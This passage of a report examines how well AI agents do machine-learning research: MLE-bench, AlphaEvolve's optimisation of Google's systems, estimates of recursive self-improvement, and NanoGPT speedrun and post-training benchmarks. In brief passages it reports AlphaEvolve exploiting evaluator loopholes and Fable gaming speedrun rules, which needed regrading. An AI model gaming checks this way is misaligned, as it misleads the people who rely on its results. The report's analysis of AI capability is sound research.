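Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared two models in the same scaffold. With eight GPUs and 24 hours for each of 30 competitions, the agent won medals in 57.8% of attempts with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and 72.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This 14-point gain from one model update is larger than the 8 points Toledo and colleagues gained by redesigning the scaffold, although the competitions were different. Cutting the number of GPUs from eight to one lowered the older model's medal rate by about 17 points.

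A newer model helps less when the scaffold limits it. *MARS* (2026) ran the AIDE scaffold on the hardest competitions and reported a medal rate of 15.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference that could be due to chance. Other scaffolds using Gemini 3 Pro have won medals in about 40% of attempts at the same competitions, though often with better hardware.

Some recent agents have also practised for this kind of work. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes one that built up its knowledge on 407 other Kaggle competitions before attempting MLE-bench. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the model itself on similar artificial tasks. High scores from these agents are weak evidence of transfer. The Gemini comparison is better evidence because the scaffold stayed the same, but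 Google may have trained the newer model on similar problems.

### Old competitions and public solutions

Kaggle winners often explain their methods on the site, and many entrants publish their code. A model trained on this material may reproduce a winning method rather than work one out, which would make its score a poor guide to how it would do on a new problem. Researchers call this contamination. Chan and colleagues had reason to worry about it because GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known dataset on Titanic passengers.

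They checked for contamination in three ways. First, they measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition by the probability it gave to each successive fragment of the competition's main page and most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did not do better on the competitions it was more familiar with. Second, they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Third, they compared the code behind medal-winning submissions with popular public solutions and found no plagiarism.

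These results are reassuring about the 2024 scores but much less so about later ones. Rewriting a competition's description doesn't change its data, and a model can reuse a winner's general approach without recognising the competition. GPT-4o may also have known winning methods that it couldn't carry out, in which case a stronger model would benefit more from the same knowledge. Some newer scaffolds search the web for winning solutions during a run, which MLE-bench's original rules forbade.

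In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) treat leakage and contamination as central problems in testing AI and recommend competitions as the remedy. Nobody can have studied the winning entry while a competition is still running. MLE-bench lacks that protection because it uses competitions that have ended.

### The same agents on medical images

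Knowing the winning method did little to help agents on harder medical problems. Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) gave AIDE and two other agents from the MLE-bench leaderboard the winners' reports on ten medical competitions from *ReX-MLE*. Some scores rose and others fell, but the agents stayed well short of the human standard in nearly all the competitions.

The researchers then built a new benchmark from 20 medical-imaging challenges, such as outlining a stroke in a brain scan or finding diseased teeth in an X-ray. Each agent ran on GPT-5 with a powerful GPU and had 24 hours per challenge. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile, and the agents' average percentiles ranged from 4.5 to 12.

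Kenia and colleagues compared the agents only with the ten best human entries, or fewer where fewer were available, so the percentiles are lower than they would be on MLE-bench's scale. An agent in the 0th percentile did worse than all of these entries but might still have beaten most of the people who entered. The raw scores show more clearly how badly the agents did. The stroke task is scored by the overlap between the area the model marks and the true area, from 0 to 1. The best human entry scored 0.79, and the agents scored between 0.00 and 0.04.

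Much of the difficulty was engineering. A brain scan is a three-dimensional volume, and a digital slide of tissue can have billions of pixels, so a program has to cut them into pieces and keep track of scale. The agents' programs often handled this badly, or ran but produced useless models. The agents also tended to overlook nnU-Net, a free and widely used tool for outlining structures in medical scans, and typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory. They did best on a challenge to rate the quality of CT images, the only one that, like most of MLE-bench, needed just a simple table of answers.

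Kenia and colleagues concluded that the choice of model mattered less than these weaknesses, but their own figures leave room for doubt. When Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-5, one agent's overlap on the stroke task rose from 0.00 to 0.65, a large improvement, though it reached only the 25th percentile. On four of the challenges, giving the agents three days instead of one raised the average percentile of two agents and lowered that of the third. These were small tests with models from 2025, so they don't show how a current model would do.

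In MLE-bench, skill at ordinary machine-learning competitions transferred poorly to some specialised ones. The agents had trouble when the data took an unfamiliar form. The subject alone doesn't explain this, since the same agents beat the human benchmark at spotting cancer in small tissue images, one of the easier tasks. Skill at implementing experiments may therefore carry over between fields less well than the similarity of the code suggests, and an AI that is good at machine-learning research could still be poor at a science with unusual data.

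### How close this is to research on frontier models

Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench partly to warn of AI that could speed up AI research. They thought a model that solved a large fraction of it could probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks. They also acknowledged that every competition, like the RE-Bench tasks, has a clear question and an agreed score, and that the data are tidy. *FML-bench* (2025) adds the criticism that managing data and formatting submissions may distract from understanding machine learning.

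There is some evidence that agents built for these competitions can also do other kinds of tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent attempted 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and beat the best published human result on six. Like the competitions, however, those tasks have a numerical target.

In the competition closest to work on frontier models, entrants predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Developers train models to make the same prediction and use them to score answers during post-training. These preferences are hard to predict. The error is about 1.10 for a model that has learned nothing and 0 for a perfect one, yet 0.984 was enough for gold among 1,688 teams. An agent that wins a medal here has done part of a language-model developer's job on a small scale. At an AI company, someone would also have to decide which people's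 preferences to collect and check that training on them made the chatbot better rather than just more flattering.

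## AlphaEvolve: a general program-search system used on its own maker's infrastructure

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs in much the same way as the agents tested on MLE-bench. The MLE-bench competitions ended long ago, so nobody needs the programs those agents write, but Google uses some of the programs AlphaEvolve finds. When Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025, code it had found was already running in Google's data centres and in the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Gemini models write the programs that AlphaEvolve tests, so Gemini had helped to make its own training cheaper.

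AlphaEvolve has also been used on open problems in mathematics and, more recently, on DNA sequencing and power grids. It is a useful case for studying transfer because the search software stays the same across these fields.

### One round of the search

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the system works. A person first writes a program that solves the problem, however badly, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. They also write an evaluator, which can return more than one score. They can add background such as equations or research papers. The software then repeats five steps, with many rounds running at once:

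1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others that scored well.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement to the parent.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a piece of the parent's code and the code that should replace it.
4. The software applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores and may later become a parent.

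The paper's worked example is itself machine-learning research. The starting program trains a network to recognise images. The prompt includes an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model's output includes a comment that the network is rather simple, and code that doubles its blocks from three to six. The code also replaces the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's numbers during training, with a variant that discourages large values. The evaluator would then train the new network and measure its accuracy.

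In 2025, AlphaEvolve used two models to write candidate programs. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many of them, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. AlphaEvolve can test each candidate on small, easy cases first and drop it if it does badly. A full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing, which is practical because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions and did no better with larger language models.

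Like some of the Kaggle agents, AlphaEvolve doesn't always start from the best program so far. Its database draws on two older methods for keeping the programs varied. One keeps the best program of each kind, even for kinds that score poorly overall. The other splits the programs into populations that develop mostly separately.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of AlphaEvolve at a time to see how much worse it did. They used two mathematical tasks: multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

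| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Background in the prompt | Left out the information about the problem | Both |
| Prompts improved by the model | Used only prompts written by people | Matrices |
| Editing of the whole program | Changed only the function that measures error | Matrices |
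| Mix of models | Used a single small model | Matrices |

Every removal made the results significantly worse. The run without evolution still had the models and the evaluator, so its worse results show that the models needed to build on earlier programs, rather than just guess many times and keep the best guess.

The choice of search method may matter less than this suggests. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate systems of this kind with two simple ones on mathematical problems. The simple systems did about as well as the elaborate ones when they all searched the same space of possible programs, and widening that space helped all of them. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so Google's exact software is evidently not essential, at least for these problems.

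A better model helps most on harder problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so beating the published record with it cost much less. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only the expensive model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety.

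These experiments suggest that AlphaEvolve's results come from both the model and the software around it. But the experiments all concern mathematics or other test problems, and Google has not published a similar breakdown for its own infrastructure.

### Four changes to Google's own systems

The first AlphaEvolve result that Google deployed was a rule for scheduling. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free, those processors are stranded, because no further job will fit. Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would take, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

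score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule tends to pick machines on which a job would use up memory and processing at the same rate. Suppose that a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, since *c* and *m* are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. Borg would choose the smaller machine, which would then have room for exactly one more such job. On the other machine, much of the memory might end up stranded.

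The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, warn that a program that scores well in a simulator may do worse on the real system. Google's engineers tested the rule on newer workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it everywhere. Their measurements matched the simulation, with the rule recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. This helps AI research only indirectly, because the scheduler isn't specific to AI.

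The second change was to a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices are too large for the chip to handle at once, so the kernel divides them into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too much time moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit in its fast memory. The best size also depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, and the evaluator timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The kernel does the same mathematics whatever the tile size, so a bad candidate could be slow but not wrong. The search used half of the matrix shapes that engineers had encountered in practice, and the team kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

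AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate each fragment of text to the others. It did this by editing code that a compiler had generated and already optimised, which engineers rarely change by hand. The edits made the attention kernel 32% faster in one important configuration and the code around it 15% faster. Engineers confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This configuration is used to run finished models on GPUs, so the speedup didn't shorten training, and Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the effect on the whole model.

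The fourth result, a change to an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, was the least consequential. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google included the change in a forthcoming chip, but the standard design software also found the same saving independently at a later design stage.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system was being used more widely. It had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that one of its circuit designs was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the next generation. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a store of recently used data, which had previously taken people months. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. The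 report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it is hard to tell how much the later work has sped up AI development.

### How big a loop these gains could make

The kernel result is the clearest case of Gemini improving its own training, and it comes with enough numbers to estimate the size of the effect. If the kernel took a fraction *f* of the original training time and then ran 1.23 times as fast, the new training time as a fraction of the old is

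1 − *f* + *f*/1.23 = 0.99

which gives *f* ≈ 0.053. The kernel therefore took about 5% of the training time. (If Google meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the answer is about 4%. The 1% is also a rounded figure, and anything from 0.5% to 1.5% would put the share between 3% and 8%.)

Even making this kernel instantaneous would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. A second 23% speedup would save only about 0.8% of the remaining training time, because the kernel would already take up a smaller share of it. Halving the training time in steps of 1% would take 69 steps. At a hypothetical rate of one step every three months, that would take 17 years, and each step would need a new part of the system with as much room for improvement as this kernel had.

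How much the scheduling rule adds to Gemini's training depends on where the recovered computing power goes. The 0.7% is a share of all Google's computing power. If Gemini's training gets only its proportional share, the two results together allow about 1.7% more training. If Gemini's training hypothetically used a tenth of Google's computing power and received everything the rule recovers, the rule alone would allow about 7% more. Either way, the rule gives a one-time increase.

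For improvements to feed on themselves, each gain also has to cause further gains. Suppose that an initial gain *g* leads to a better model, which finds a further gain of *rg*, and so on. The total is

*g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.1, a gain of 1% grows to 1.11% and stops there. Growth continues without limit only if *r* is at least 1, which means that each 1% gain has to produce another of at least 1%. Nobody has measured *r* for AlphaEvolve, but a model that gets 1% more training for the same money will be only very slightly better at writing kernels. Novikov and colleagues themselves called the gains moderate and put the time for one turn of the loop at months.

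This approach may have more potential than the 1% suggests, since that figure is small mostly because the kernel was a small part of the training run. If AlphaEvolve could make every part 1.23 times as fast, the whole run would speed up by the same factor. Google's kernel was also written by experts, and gains can be much larger where people have put in less effort. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that this took three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, reported roughly a fourfold speedup for models that predict the forces between atoms. Such gains are hard to repeat on the same system because the first round uses up the easy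 improvements.

The time saved for engineers may matter more than the computing power. Novikov and colleagues report that kernel work that used to take several months now takes days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that came with the paper, gives the earlier time as weeks, but either would be a large saving. Engineers can spend that time on other improvements, so the benefit to AI research could exceed the 1%. Novikov and colleagues also suggest training the next Gemini to do unaided what the current one can do only with AlphaEvolve. That would improve the model directly and could raise *r* considerably, but they present it as future work.

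### The same search in mathematics, genomics and power grids

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Some of the improvements were small. In eleven dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The method taught in school needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49.

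AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. The program uses gradient descent, the same technique that trains neural networks. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, the starting values and the function that measures error, and added random noise to help the search explore. A machine-learning engineer would try much the same things after a disappointing training run, so the approach matters for the question of transfer.

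The scientific results of 2026 are even closer to AI research. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The power-grid problem was to decide how much each power station should produce without exceeding the network's physical limits. A neural network trained for this gave workable answers 14% of the time before AlphaEvolve's changes and more than 88% of the time after them. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads science at Google DeepMind, says the potential to stabilise grids was demonstrated in simulations, so it has not yet been tested on a real grid.

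In both cases AlphaEvolve helped a science by improving a neural network. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has also used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for scientific software on its Frontier supercomputer, which is much the same work as writing kernels for Gemini. Because the fields overlap, these results are weaker evidence that skills transfer between distant fields. The overlap also means that an AI doing computational science will often have to do machine-learning research, which makes it harder to build an AI that is good at computational science but bad at machine-learning research.

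### How much people contributed

The strongest argument for transfer is that the system needs little adjustment between fields. Anyone has been able to use AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud since July 2026, and customers supply only a starting program and an evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists what Google provides: the language models, the program database, the software that builds prompts and the logic that connects them. None of this is specific to AI research. The models in the 2025 paper were also Google's general ones, so the results can't be due to a scaffold or a model built only for improving Gemini.

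But the evaluator and the starting program matter. Georgiev and colleagues, who included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but the system always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

One of their experiments shows how much a hint can matter. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many grid points as possible. In a two-dimensional grid with *q* points on each side, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It made rapid progress and eventually found several ways to do it. For *q* around 10,000,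 ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rises from about a hundred thousand to a million. AlphaEvolve evidently had the skill to solve the problem but needed someone to tell it that a much better solution existed.

Designing the evaluator can be just as important. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score that counts touching cylinders gives no credit for cylinders that almost touch, and the search went faster with a score based on the distances between them. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes. For example, if an evaluator checked a condition only at certain points, the search could find a solution that violated it between those points.

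Working out what to ask AlphaEvolve for can take much longer than writing the code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. This is compatible with a set-up time of a few hours, because the first evaluator someone writes often doesn't work.

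On Google's infrastructure, too, engineers presumably already knew that tile sizes mattered, that a rule could safely change them, and that running time was the right measure. Novikov and colleagues report a success rate for their mathematical problems but describe only four engineering problems, all successes. Nobody outside Google knows how many kernels or circuits AlphaEvolve failed to improve.

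The results also don't rule out direct training. Google hasn't said how much the Gemini 2.0 models were trained to write kernels or training code, and their training data certainly included a great deal about machine learning. Claims of scientific discovery have the same problem. Researchers at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a formula for death rates in old age, published in the 1990s, without knowledge of that literature. But the formula may well have been in Gemini's training data.

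AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that general coding skill carries over to optimising AI systems once someone has chosen a target and a way to score it. It is much weaker evidence that the skill carries over to choosing the target. Georgiev and colleagues reached a similar view of its work in mathematics, where it did best on problems that needed the right combination of standard ideas and seemed unsuited to problems that needed a deep new idea.

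### GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's serving costs

OpenAI has reported larger gains without a specialised search system. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had helped to optimise the software that manages the infrastructure it runs on. Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, had rewritten the kernels that OpenAI uses to run its models for customers. The model worked through Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and its rewrites helped to reduce the total cost of serving by 20%.

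This is stronger evidence of what a model can do but weaker evidence of transfer. OpenAI says the rewriting worked partly because it had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in two programming languages, Triton and Gluon, which is direct training on AI engineering. OpenAI doesn't report how well the model would have done without that training, so how much its general ability contributed is unknown.

Sol also did work closer to research, on the speculative decoding that OpenAI uses to speed up its models. In this method, a small draft model guesses the next several fragments of text and the main model checks all the guesses at once. When the guesses are right, the main model produces several fragments in the time it normally takes to produce one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It then started and monitored the draft model's training, stepping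 in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI says this work increased the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

These experiments covered more of the research process than AlphaEvolve's edits did, including designing experiments and supervising a training run. The target was still convenient, because a program can count how many of the draft model's guesses the main model accepts, and a small draft model is much cheaper to train than a frontier one. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published a day later, adds that people led the process in which Sol did all this.

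A 20% reduction in serving costs lets the same hardware serve 25% more requests, but it speeds up AI research only if some of the savings go to research. If a company split its computing power evenly between serving and research, and moved the whole saving to research, researchers would have 20% more computing power. OpenAI passed at least part of its savings on to customers, cutting the prices of its two smaller GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%. Faster generation could also help research more directly, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce a huge number of attempts.

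This work would probably count as recursive self-improvement under OpenAI's broad definition. OpenAI nevertheless judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

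## The NanoGPT speedrun and post-training tests: improving how language models are trained

A faster kernel makes training cheaper but doesn't change how the model learns. Changing how a model learns is more central to AI research, and several groups have tested whether agents can do it. In these tests, the agent usually tries to improve a small language model. In some of them, unlike in RE-Bench, people have already found the easy gains.

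### From 45 minutes to under two

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. The model has 124 million adjustable numbers, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, and everyone trains it on the same eight GPUs. A run ends when the model's loss on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next, so a loss of 3.28 corresponds to a probability of about 4%. Entrants can change the network's design, the optimiser, the training schedule and the kernels.

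Training took about 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, volunteers had set 82 successive records and cut the time to under two minutes. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Adaptations of existing ideas sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

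That early invention was Muon, an optimiser that developers have since used in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A contest on a tiny model can therefore produce a method that is useful for frontier models, although many tricks that help a model of this size may not help one a thousand times larger.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were built specifically for this kind of research, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One did discover that a setting in the training code had no effect, which people had missed for months. The records don't show how many failed attempts came before these successes, what they cost or how much the people helped.

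### What people pay for a 1% speedup

To get comparable figures, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun for a study called *Expenditure Horizon*. The study compares what agents and people achieve for the same money. Let *s*ᴀ(*x*) be the improvement an agent finds with a budget of *x* dollars, and *s*ʜ(*x*) the improvement people find. The expenditure horizon is the largest *x* for which

*s*ᴀ(*x*) ≥ *s*ʜ(*x*)

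Above that budget, people achieve more than agents for the same money. The measure works only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. An agent that beat people at every budget would have no finite horizon, as METR (2026) notes in a guide to such measures.

METR estimated the human effort for this comparison in two ways. First, it interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records, which took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Second, it had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and guess how long the work took. The guesses were too low for the six records with known times, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

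The estimate is probably too low. It excludes around 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews. The estimate also excludes the research by others that contributors borrowed, and the cost of computing. One of the contributors said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and computing cost only $3,000 to $4,000 for each contributor across all their records.

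### What the agents found for $10,000

METR gave six models, ranging from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, up to $10,000 each to cover GPUs and the cost of running the model. They started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could work for five days and use 32 GPUs.

Training times and losses vary from run to run, so METR re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times to rule out luck. All of the progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave them horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

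Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, people would gain 1.32% for that money, so Opus had also gained 1.32% by then. With $10,000, people would gain 4%, or 3.4 seconds, while Opus gained 1.3 seconds. People would have made the same improvement as Opus for about $3,750.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
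|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The table also shows how early the agents ran out of ideas. If people cost $10,000 per 1% gain, Opus's horizon of $14,400 means a gain of 1.44%, only 0.12 points more than it had at $3,300. METR's setup was wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of most agents' costs, but a cheaper setup would mostly have brought the agents to the same ceiling sooner. METR compares this to sending out an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, which does little good once those branches are bare.

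The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. These accounted for roughly 60% of Opus's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which the model developed by timing the steps of its own training runs. Most of the other changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would be less useful for other models. Some were too brittle to accept, such as stopping as soon as the loss first reached the target.

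METR concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed little to progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had put in work worth about $250,000. The study didn't test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

### Newer models on the optimiser track

METR's study didn't include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested all three on another version of the speedrun, in which entrants can change little except the optimiser and its settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the company published in August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry at the time took 2,600.

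Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. The best models ran for longer, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared all the models at equal time or equal numbers of experiments. Small differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model could be 54 steps apart after a day, about 8% of the gap.

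Since GPT-5.5 was one of the two best models in METR's study, Fable 5 would probably have a much longer expenditure horizon. The size of the increase is unknown because Prime Intellect didn't estimate the cost of the human progress on this track.

Nearly all the models had similar ideas, and the differences in their results came from how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed it for a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. These habits would be just as useful in a biology laboratory, so the results are some evidence that general scientific skill carries over to AI research. However, the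 models may have been trained on the speedrun itself. METR points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the same weakness in an earlier experiment, in which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read other people's entries. Over two weeks and about 10,000 training runs, both beat what was then the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. But they relied on human ideas to keep improving, and staff intervened about 100 times. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on its starting point.

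Fable has beaten a human record in a similar contest, for training a network to recognise small images. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, it cut the best time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by introducing a technique that lowers the images' resolution. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement. Some of Fable's apparent gains came from exploiting the rules, and people had to do a lot of regrading to separate those from the real improvement.

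### Reproducing a record and setting one

Researchers at Meta had used the speedrun's history for an easier kind of test. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the first records into tasks. The agent gets the training program from the previous record and tries to match the next one. It may also get hints, in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in plain language, a miniature paper, or a combination of these. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup it recovers:

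(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

If a record cut training from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets it down to nine, it scores 0.5.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 0.2. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 0.46, when given all three hints. It did much worse when it had to build on its own earlier work instead of starting each task from the human program, recovering about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and none of the third.

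These models were from early 2025. Newer ones would surely score higher, but partly by recalling known improvements instead of finding their own. When METR tried starting agents from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some from later records. METR discarded those runs and used record 78 for the main study because none of the models, when asked, showed any knowledge of later records.

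Even without this problem, reproducing a record requires much less than setting one. A contributor interviewed by METR estimated that record 34 took about 25 hours, with 20 spent finding the idea and only three to five tuning it. A hint saves the agent most of those 20 hours. The agent also knows from the hint that the idea is good, so if the new program is slow, the code must be at fault. Someone testing their own idea doesn't know whether to fix the code or drop the idea, and Grok 4.5 kept getting this decision wrong. Reproduction is still worth testing, since an agent that can't implement an improvement from a description can't reliably test its own ideas either.

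### Post-training a small model in ten hours

The speedrun covers pretraining only. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training. Each agent gets one GPU and ten hours to raise a small pretrained model's score on a benchmark. It has internet access but no starting code or data. It may not train on the benchmark's questions or submit a different model, and a language model checks each run for violations. The test uses four models and seven benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

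In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Their developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain was possible without training. Pretrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples raised the average to 18.1%.

Agents sometimes beat a model's own developers on a single benchmark. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was making a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only one skill.

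Newer models have done much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, gives results for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B:

| Benchmark | Before post-training | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Health advice | 0.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Creative writing | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
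| Average of all seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the official version. The best agent in March had closed 36%, though that figure covers all four small models. Sol did best on tasks where a program can check the answer and was still far behind in creative writing, where another model judges the results.

Nearly all the agents Rank and colleagues tested used the simplest method, training the model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second step. The agents put their effort into choosing data and adjusting settings, and many stopped after two or three hours.

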